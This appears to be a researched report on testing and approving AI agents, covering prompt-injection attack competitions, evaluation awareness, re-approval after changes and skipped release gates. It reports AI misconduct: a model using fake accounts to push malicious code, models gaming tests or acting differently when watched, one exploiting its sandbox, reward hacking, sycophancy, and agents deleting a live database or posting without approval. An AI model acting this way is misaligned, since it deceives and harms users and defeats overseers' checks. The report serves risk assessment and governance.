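The security company Gray Swan runs public attack competitions. In one whose results came out in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, including email assistants, shopping bots and programming agents. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model was breached at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

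An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. That criterion suits a personal assistant whose owner is watching, but it is too strict for the retailer. No staff member reads along with the support agent, and an address sent openly to a stranger is still a leak. For that reason alone, the retailer's rate of successful attacks could be higher than the measured rate.

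Staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the American and British government testing bodies helped write the paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's model did best. An earlier, larger contest that Gray Swan held with Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). That is also about 3%, but the rules and models differed, so the similar rates don't mean that security stayed the same.

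Newer models do better on some measures. In its June 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog citing the same card, adaptive attacks on programming tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

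In December 2026 Gray Swan also opened a public tracker of its own tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of compromise across 15 different injection attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table below treats these figures as the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, and fills in missing data by assuming that attempts are independent.

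| Model and test | After one attempt | After many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 competition | 0.5% | 39% after 100 (calculated) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2026 competition | 8.5% | over 99% after 100 (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December tracker | 0.16% (calculated) | 2.3% after 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December tracker | 17% (calculated) | 94.3% after 15 |

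Even for Gemini 4 Argon, which has the best result in the table, an attacker with 1,000 tries would get through 79% of the time if the rate held for every attempt. The calculated figures are rough, for the reasons above, but a sponsor who quotes only the left-hand column leaves out the risk from an attacker who has time for many tries.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model responds to being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people keep track of AI agents are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

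Given this figure, nobody can assume the model took the test for real work, so evaluators need some other reason to expect a clean result to carry over to live use. But the figure comes from one test of one model, and it doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the model raised the same question in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use.

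Earlier work found that models can have trouble recognizing a careful test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, and the models did little better than chance at telling transcripts of these tests from records of real use. But the study came out in April and covered models of the Opus 4.5 generation, and newer models may be better at telling the two apart.

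Some evidence suggests that models now behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line stated that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). This was a couple of days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that is obviously a test might understate how often a model would cheat elsewhere.

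In its own audit, Anthropic used a judge model to score how far awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's behavior. It found that this awareness had influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives neither the size nor the direction of that influence. Readers therefore can't tell whether to discount the model's safety results, or by how much.

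During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An outside observer would see the same clean result in either case.

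Testers have usually looked for signs that a model recognizes a test in the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this method is becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was reading it. Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues that the better a model is at evading an assessment, the less that assessment should count. It adds that testers could, in theory, measure this ability and use it to decide how much to trust a good result.

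Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. So when a model recognises a test, a pass loses much more of its value as evidence than a failure does.

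These studies measured cheating, sabotage and attacks by the model itself, but the retailer has more to fear from strangers' emails than from its own model taking shortcuts. The studies don't show whether a model resists a hostile email better when the email appears to be part of a test. The retailer's sandbox, with its invented customers, is easy to recognise as a test, though. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software teams to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Shadow mode is a better place to attack the agent, because testers can mix hostile emails with real ones and compare the attacks' success rate with the rate in the sandbox.

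### What tests are still good for

Tests are good at finding faults. One successful attack proves that a fault exists, whatever the statistics, and the testers can report it to the engineers the same day. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes an outside tester who saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but learned of the incident before customers could. The retailer's test found the hole only half the time and measured no attack rate, yet it doubled the value of the launch decision.

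Two teams of testers working separately can estimate how many faults are left, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, and the total is about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is higher if some faults are hard for everyone to find, so six is a minimum.

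Ranking two options takes less testing than measuring the risk of either. In 100 attempts on each, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition would be breached about once or not at all, and the least resistant eight or nine times. Tests can also show progress over time. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round models' safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, though every system they tested remained vulnerable.

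A retailer can rank models only if they were all given the same test, and suppliers' published figures rarely come from a shared test. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers and found that they measure prompt injection differently. Anthropic used Gray Swan's benchmark, an adaptive attack tool and 129 browser environments, while OpenAI relied on an internal evaluation. The retailer would do better to run its own attacks on both models inside its own agent.

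The same model can resist attacks in one set-up and often fail in another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment and withstood 6,000 in the email challenge. But when it operated a screen, attackers usually got through within 200 attempts, and they still did in 57.1% of cases with the safeguards on. The attackers and their methods differed between these tests, so the set-up may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a supplier's figure for a model can't replace a test of the system that uses it.

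Testers can check some parts of an AI system without attacking them. Dutta and Moharir read the declared permissions of 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high independence with powerful tools. They offer this as a list of which agents to review first, not as a verdict on safety. Ordinary code is also simple to test. A refund program with a $500 cap gives the same answer to the same request every time, so a tester learns more about it by requesting $499, $500 and $501 than by sending thousands of clever emails.

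No affordable test is likely to show that an attacker will succeed less than once in 50,000 tries. A test can show that an attacker who succeeds can take at most $500 a day and open no record but their own, because those limits are set in code that a tester can check in an afternoon. The approvers are right that tests can support an official's signature, provided it rests on limits like these. The agencies' doubt applies to claims about how often attacks will succeed.

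### Evidence that would settle it

The direct way to settle the dispute is to compare test results with what happens after launch. Each organisation would record its agent's test results on the day of launch. A year later, someone outside these organisations would count the break-ins and check whether the agents that tested well had fewer.

Checking whether test results predict break-ins takes many launches, because break-ins are rare. Among 200 agents with an average yearly break-in risk of 5%, about ten would be broken into in a year. Suppose eight of those were in the half with the worse test results and two in the better half. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 11% of the time. With 1,000 agents, a split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. No single company launches that many agents, so organisations would have to use the same tests and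 share their results.

Comparing test results with a year of real use would require counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, because an agent nobody attacked will have no successful attacks whatever its test results were. Logs of failed tool calls, which David C recommends for other reasons, would give a rough count of attempts.

Some figures from live use are available. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports, alongside test findings, that one kind of unwanted action, taken to finish the user's task, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Small rates still add up across heavy use, as Gray Swan says of cheating in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a million completions a day, 0.01% would be 100. When a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence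 that anyone had done so to produce truly dangerous content, SecurityWeek reported. In both cases Anthropic was checking its own product and could count only what its monitoring caught.

An easier check is to run each organisation's pre-launch tests, unchanged, on the version that failed after a known break-in. If those tests usually catch the flaw, the organisations skipped them or ignored the results, and better enforcement would help. If they usually miss it, the agencies' phrase "nearly impossible" is close to the truth, and approvals based on such tests offer little protection.

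## Whether an approval stays valid when the system changes

A test covers only the version tested, even if it predicts break-ins well. Suppose the retailer's risk owner approves the support agent in March on good evidence. By November the supplier has replaced the model, the head of support has rewritten the agent's instructions twice, and the agent has a new tool for tracking parcels.

Some people treat approval as an event, so the March signature stays valid until it expires or someone withdraws it. This is roughly how CMS works when it approves a system for three years. Others treat approval as a condition the system must keep meeting, so the signature lapses when the facts behind it change. The two views differ most when nobody does anything. Under the first, the agent keeps running until somebody objects, while under the second it stops or loses some of its powers until somebody shows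 that the March evidence still applies.

Hardly anyone holds either view strictly. If an approval lapsed whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, the agent would be switched off for much of the year, and even CMS attaches conditions to its three-year approval. People mostly disagree about which changes matter and who has to notice them.

### What changes after launch

| What changes | Example at the retailer | Who knows first |
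|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | A new version replaces the one the team tested | The supplier |
| The prompts, meaning the agent's standing instructions | "Be more generous before Christmas" | The support team |
| Connected tools | The parcel firm's tracking service starts to return free text | The parcel firm |
| Permissions | The agent gets access to order histories to answer one kind of question | Whoever manages the logins |
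| Data | A new product brings complaints unlike any in the tests | Perhaps nobody |
| Users | Business customers, whose refunds are larger, start to use the agent | The sales team |
| Attackers | Someone finds an email that works on similar agents | The attackers |

The right-hand column does not include the security reviewer. The last row is the most awkward case because the risk has grown even though the agent has not changed since March.

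The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an invented company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and so gains the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work.

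The broad access was a mistake from the first day, and a later review of the permissions might have caught it. The other agents' reliance is harder to catch because it grew after launch. Any record of it would be in those agents' change logs, and a reviewer who opened the procurement agent's own file would find no change.

### How much a model swap can matter

Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker gives some idea of how much models differ. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

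Cheating rates also vary widely within one company's range. Gray Swan's tracker puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. A customer who moved from Neon to Flash would keep the same supplier but get a model that cheated nearly eight times as often in this test. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, Gray Swan traces the habit to training, saying that a model rewarded for passing a check "can learn to pass it without doing the ...". At the retailer, such a model might close complaints without solving them if the sponsor's figures are based on closed tickets.

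The tracker compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a supplier updates one of them. Its scenarios also lack the retailer's instructions, tools and refund limits, and a 62.8% rate there doesn't mean that most customers would get a dishonest reply. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model resists attackers, which the tracker tests separately. The two most resistant models in that test were both Google's, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, but Google's Flash had the worst cheating rate that iAfrica reports. Swapping models could therefore reduce one risk and raise another.

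The percentages also depend on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own benchmark of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the benchmark's figures as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1%, and 78% for Grok, compared with Gray Swan's 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Both tests rank Claude well ahead of Grok, so either might help the retailer choose a model, but the retailer can't use either test's percentages in a risk estimate.

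Mantas Mazeika, who worked on that benchmark, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. But an instruction that works on one version may do little on another. In peralice's small experiment, for instance, the one added line changed Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than Fable 5.1's. So when a team swaps the model but keeps its tuned instructions, the effect of those instructions may change too.

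### Rules for which changes reopen the decision

The simplest remedy is a list, written before launch, of the changes that send a system back for approval. The retailer might use it like this:

1. The team records what the March approval rested on, including the model version, the instructions, the tools, the permissions, the kinds of customer and the test results.
2. Anyone who wants to alter an item on the record tells the security reviewer first.
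3. The reviewer sorts the change. A new stock reply needs a colleague's check, a new model version needs the old tests again, and a new tool, permission or group of customers goes to the risk owner.
4. Once a month, somebody compares the record with the running system, because people will forget the second step.

The six agencies recommend something close to the fourth step. They want organisations to keep a trusted register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that aren't on it. They also recommend a list of approved tools and their versions. In the procurement case, checking the running agents against the register would help only if the register also recorded which agents depend on which.

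The European Union's AI Act requires a provider to put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", unless the provider defined the change in advance during the first assessment and documented it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that advance definition has to be. The rule is also untried for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 legislators delayed the Act's high-risk requirements for these devices to August 2028.

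Europe's older device rules already require a new assessment after a significant change. Freyer and colleagues report that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models, which don't change after reaching the market. Two of the five authors work for the device maker Philips and a law firm, so they have some interest in lighter rules, but their account of the incentive is plausible. A static model isn't necessarily safe, because its accuracy declines as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change. Requiring a new assessment to catch dangerous changes can therefore also discourage useful updates.

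The retailer would face the same pressure if every change restarted its six-stage release process, which takes about half a year. Anthropic published test results for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by 9 November it had released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A retailer using these models would still be approving the first version when the third came out.

A shorter check for new model versions could consist of a test on the stored emails, a round of attacks in the sandbox and two weeks of shadow mode, which would cover about 7,700 tickets. If the new version makes a certain serious mistake in 5 of every 1,000 tickets and the old one made it in 1, the new version's drafts will contain about 38 of these mistakes instead of about 8. That difference is easy to see, and customers don't receive the drafts written in shadow mode.

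### Continuous authorisation

Under continuous authorisation, the approval has no expiry date, and ongoing monitoring replaces the periodic review. The official decides in advance what to measure and which results are unacceptable, and software collects the measurements while the system runs. When a result is unacceptable, the official restricts what the system can do or switches it off, and sometimes the software does this immediately.

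NIST's framework allows an approval to stay valid as a system changes, which it calls ongoing authorisation, but only after a full initial review and only where the organisation has a monitoring programme that works. The US Defense Department has had a version for ordinary software since 2022, which similarly requires monitoring and the ability to respond to attacks as they happen. It is hard to say whether this saves time, because Carroll found no baseline figures on how long approvals took before.

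Monitoring is attractive because it can detect changes nobody announced. If the supplier replaces the model, or customers discover a phrase that always gets them a refund, the monitored figures may change even though no one has reported anything.

AI agents make monitoring harder, however. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can follow, that their logs are long and repetitive, and that a tool may act outside the part of the system the organisation watches. Using software to read the logs only partly helps. When the AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, it refined the monitor several times and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. It still presented the cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

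Suppose the retailer skips the shadow run and relies on monitoring. Staff read one ticket in ten, or 385 a week, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each. They raise the alarm if they find two or more serious mistakes in a week. At the old rate of 1 in 1,000, that alarm goes off by chance about three times a year. If a model update raises the rate to 5 in 1,000, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 57%, and on average the agent will have made more than 30 of these mistakes before the alarm goes off.

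That may be tolerable for $30 refunds sent to the wrong person, but not for customers' addresses. Monitoring would have helped even less in the procurement case, because the attacker's payments looked like ordinary business.

### Changes approved in advance

The third remedy is to approve some future changes along with the original system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the best-developed version. A manufacturer that plans to update its AI can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The current edition dates from August 2025.

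- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software or people will carry it out.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

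The manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that the work followed the protocol, then documents the change and releases it without a new application. If the updated model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The FDA can seize a device or seek an injunction if the manufacturer departs from the plan.

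The 2024 guidance recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner. A plan to "improve the model as needed" would fail. The device must also keep its intended use.

Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has had such an update. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The protocol, set before the comparison, required that the new version not be worse than the old by 10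 percentage points or more, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. It found 37 of the 83 patients and version 1 found 34, a difference too small to call an improvement. With an interval of the same width, a version that found three fewer patients than version 1 would also have passed. If each update only had to come close to the one before, three such updates could together lower the share of patients found by more than 10 percentage points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, compared version 2 with the version the FDA originally authorised, which prevents this gradual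 decline.

The choice of patients is a weaker part of the test. Testing both versions on the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show whether either version works with today's scanners. A manufacturer that tests successive updates on one fixed set may also choose versions that happen to do well on it.

The main drawback of such plans is that somebody has to foresee the change. Freyer and colleagues, who welcome a European proposal to adopt them, note that makers of innovative devices often can't do so. They add that the plans don't suit systems that keep learning from new data, or agents that consult databases whose contents change. Experience in the United States also suggests that a plan gives manufacturers only as much freedom as the regulator will accept.

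The retailer can't describe the supplier's next model either, but it could specify the tests any new model must pass. Its plan might allow a new version once it does as well as the March version on the stored emails, the sandbox attacks and two weeks of shadow mode. The risk is lower because the refund program caps payments at $500 a day regardless of the model. Changing the model invalidates the part of the March approval that relied on the model's own test results, but the part that relied on ordinary code stays valid as long as the tools and permissions don't change.

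### What the contract has to allow

All of this assumes that the retailer knows when the model changes and can keep the old one while it tests the new one. Only the contract with the supplier can guarantee that. Suppliers commonly let customers choose a fixed, dated version of a model, and retire old versions after giving notice. The notice needs to be long enough for the retailer to test the replacement. If the retailer's shorter check takes a month and it gets only two weeks' notice, it must choose between using an untested model and having no agent.

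A right to refuse an update needs an end date, because the old model can be the more dangerous one. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5. After the switch, a right to reverse the update is more useful. Rare faults that only a canary release reveals may take about eight weeks to appear at 10% of traffic, so the supplier would have to keep the old version available for at least that long. The supplier will pass on some of the cost of running both versions.

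Attackers reuse what works, so an attack that succeeds on another customer's agent running the same model might also succeed on the retailer's. The contract could require the supplier to report such an attack within a few days, with enough detail for the retailer to test for it. Suppliers have reasons to resist, including embarrassment and the risk that somebody learns the attack from the report. The retailer should accept the same duty to report attacks to the supplier, and should also ask its parcel firm and other tool providers for notice of changes.

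A small retailer may be unable to negotiate any of this. It can choose a supplier whose standard terms include fixed versions, or download an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers and which changes only when the retailer replaces it. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests. The retailer would therefore be accepting a larger risk to avoid one that can change without warning, which makes sense only if it relies mainly on limits enforced in code for its security.

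### What would settle it

The most useful figure would be how often a re-test after an update finds a fault that monitoring would have missed. An organisation could measure this by re-testing each new version and also running its usual monitoring on that version in shadow mode, without telling the monitoring staff what the re-test found. Faults that only the re-test finds would justify reopening approvals. If there are almost none, continuous authorisation is enough for model updates.

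If a re-test costs $2,000 and a fault that slips past monitoring costs $100,000, re-testing pays for itself when it catches such a fault in more than 1 in 50 updates. Showing that the true rate is lower would take about 150 consecutive updates without such a fault. A retailer whose supplier issues five versions a year would need 30 years to see that many, so organisations would have to pool their results. The pool would have to cover several suppliers, because retailers using the same model would largely be testing the same updates.

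The same incident records could show whether rules that reopen an approval after a system change are well targeted. For each incident, an investigator would note what, if anything, had changed in the system since its last approval. If most incidents follow a new model, tool or permission, the rules cover the right changes. If most occur in unchanged systems because attackers or customers have changed, the rules would not have triggered a new review, and the money would be better spent on monitoring and on limits that apply no matter who sends the system input.

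## Why gates are skipped, waived or passed under pressure

Rules for reopening an approval have no effect on a system that was never approved. The US Department of Agriculture's own regulations have required an authorisation to operate since 2014, but 73 of its 82 working AI uses had started without one, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026.

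Supporters of formal approval conclude from such cases that organisations need stronger gates that busy teams can't skip. Advocates of speed conclude that gates don't work, because most teams ignored this one and officials with a deadline tend to sign whatever reaches them. Amazon's leaders drew the first conclusion in March 2026, when they insisted on more oversight of AI-assisted code changes after such changes disrupted the company's shopping business, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*.

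The argument tends to repeat itself because people say "the gate failed" about quite different events. The agriculture department's figure can't show whether authorisation would have made those 73 uses safer, because none of them went through it. An official who signs an authorisation after receiving a serious warning is better evidence against gates.

### The gate that teams went round

The inspectors worked from the department's 2024 list of AI uses. Nine of those uses had an authorisation, but two of the nine lacked some of the required paperwork.

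The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they could be high-impact under OMB's rules, and asked for the records showing how the department had classified each one. The chief information officer's staff had not done or documented the reviews as required. This small, selected sample doesn't show how common the failure was across the department, but reviews mattered most for these uses.

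The inspectors blamed a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". The department had met its deadlines for appointing a chief AI officer and publishing an AI strategy, but had missed the later ones for updating its policies and applying the minimum practices to high-impact uses.

It agreed to four remedies:

- by 30 June 2026, a checklist for every IT purchase, which the chief AI officer or a delegate approves or refuses
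- by 30 September, a standard impact assessment for every AI use
- by 31 December, a review of its IT policies, with new ones where needed
- by 31 December, a process for reconsidering a system's authorisation when somebody adds AI to it

The checklist is probably the best of these, because it puts the gate at a point where staff already have to stop. But it misses AI that staff can use without a purchase, such as a free chatbot in a browser. The fourth remedy might catch a feature that a supplier adds to existing software, if somebody notices it. None of the four sets a date for authorising or switching off the 73 uses that were already running.

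The inspectors could not verify the list because it relies on the people who run each AI use to report it once a year, so the true number may be higher than 73. They did not compare AI with the department's ordinary software, which may have the same problem. They reported that the systems "could be vulnerable" but did not report any break-ins.

### A warning without a number

In April 2025 OpenAI did review an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the review included a warning. The update made the model sycophantic, as OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

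Before the launch, OpenAI ran its stored tests, and the results looked good. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

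OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' unease and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call".

The user trial was very unlikely to give the right answer. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and then judged it partly by whether users liked the replies. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made the launch look safer. The retailer could make the same mistake with its support agent, because customers will give excellent ratings to an agent that grants every refund.

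OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before launch. It also promised that testers' impressions of problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the usage figures look good. In some cases it will offer a new version to volunteers first.

Whether the blocking rule lasts will depend on how often testers feel uneasy about a sound model. If one update in ten had a serious fault, and testers were uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and a third of the sound ones, they would object to 8 faulty and 30 sound updates in every 100. About four in five of their objections would be false alarms. If an objection leads to a week of tests on whatever bothered the testers, the delay is reasonable. If it cancels the update, managers will soon start to discount the testers' concerns again. OpenAI did not say who may lift a block, or on what evidence.

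### Security reviewed after the announcement

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, for release on 18 June. The feature takes regular screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen on their PC. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that an attacker could steal someone's entire history with a few lines of code, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024).

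Microsoft soon promised, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, that users would have to prove they were present before searching, and that the search index would be encrypted. On 13 June it also withdrew the public release and offered Recall first to volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

In September, Microsoft described a redesign in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). The new design keeps the pictures and the keys that unlock them in a walled-off part of the computer's memory, which even an administrator's account can't read. The company also reported months of design reviews and attack tests by its own specialists, plus a review by an outside firm, but did not say when this work began. Either the reviews began before May and did not stop the first design, or Microsoft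 announced a release date before they had begun.

ITPro's *Microsoft's Recall delayed once again as roll-out fiasco continues* (2024) counted three delays that year. Recall's general release began in April 2025, ten months after the original date. Microsoft may have thought in May 2024 that it had no time for a redesign, but it had to do one anyway, during a public delay.

The dispute continued after the redesign. In March 2026 Alexander Hagenah, who works for the Swiss stock exchange operator SIX, sent Microsoft a new way to extract Recall's data. A program with an ordinary user's rights can insert code into a part of Recall outside the protected memory and copy the pictures after Recall has unlocked them. Hagenah described the protected memory as strong and the software next to it as weak. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft does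 not consider this a vulnerability, because the attack needs local access as the logged-in user and stays within Recall's documented design. Microsoft's position is defensible, but malicious software often runs as the logged-in user. Microsoft's own post from September 2024 had described time limits meant to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in.

By April 2026 fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026). Digitec's *Insider* relayed a report, unconfirmed by Microsoft, that people inside the company consider the current version a failure. In October TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* described a feature in testing called Context Vault. Users add items to it by hand and it takes no automatic pictures, so an attacker would find only what the user had chosen to keep.

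The release gate for Recall, a new part of Windows, worked late. It worked because researchers around the world wanted to attack the feature and published what they found before the release date. A retailer's support agent is unlikely to get that kind of outside scrutiny.

### A precedent from before AI

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, opened on 1 October 2013. Four days earlier CMS, the agency that runs it, had authorised it for six months, although CMS's security contractor had never been able to test all the protections in one complete version. CMS's own guide told officials to refuse a system with open high-risk findings, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that CMS had approved part of the site on 3 September with two such findings open. Four states had not met the security requirements for connecting to the site, and CMS gave them 60-day permits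 because it thought it critically important that every state could connect. The conditions attached to these approvals did some good. CMS took the parts approved on 3 September offline when it could not fix them in time, and it fully tested the enrolment system in December. The four states corrected their faults, and CMS said the permits had led to no loss of data. GAO (2016) later reported 316 security-related incidents affecting the site up to March 2015, but without a comparable site that had finished its tests, we can't tell whether the early approval caused any of them.

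### Agents that nobody put live

Companies rarely publish the approval history of an AI agent that later fails. The fullest public account from 2026 comes from Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. When it hit a login mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage area, and in nine seconds it deleted the company's live database and latest backups.

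The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant only for managing website addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, gave every token full powers, according to Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*. The agent also broke the safety rules PocketOS had written for it. The newest backup Crane could recover himself was three months old, so customers lost three months of reservations, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Railway later recovered the deleted data, ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports.

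Crane describes no decision to let the agent act on the live database, and he believed it was working in the test environment. In effect, the agent went live when it used the token, and nobody noticed. A formal approval would probably have covered the test environment but not the token, because nobody at PocketOS seems to have known what the token could do.

Something similar happened at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see, according to Futurism. Meta stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee should have checked the answer. But few reviewers would have thought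 a forum reply needed a gate.

### What pushes people past a gate

When the launch date is fixed and building overruns, the lost time comes out of testing, because testing comes last. Suppose the retailer plans eight weeks of testing, which would have a 50% chance of finding a hole in its code, and the building work runs five weeks late. If the chance of finding the hole is the same every week, the remaining three weeks have only a 23% chance of finding it. The risk has risen without anyone deciding to accept it, and the official receives a report with the same headings as after a full eight weeks.

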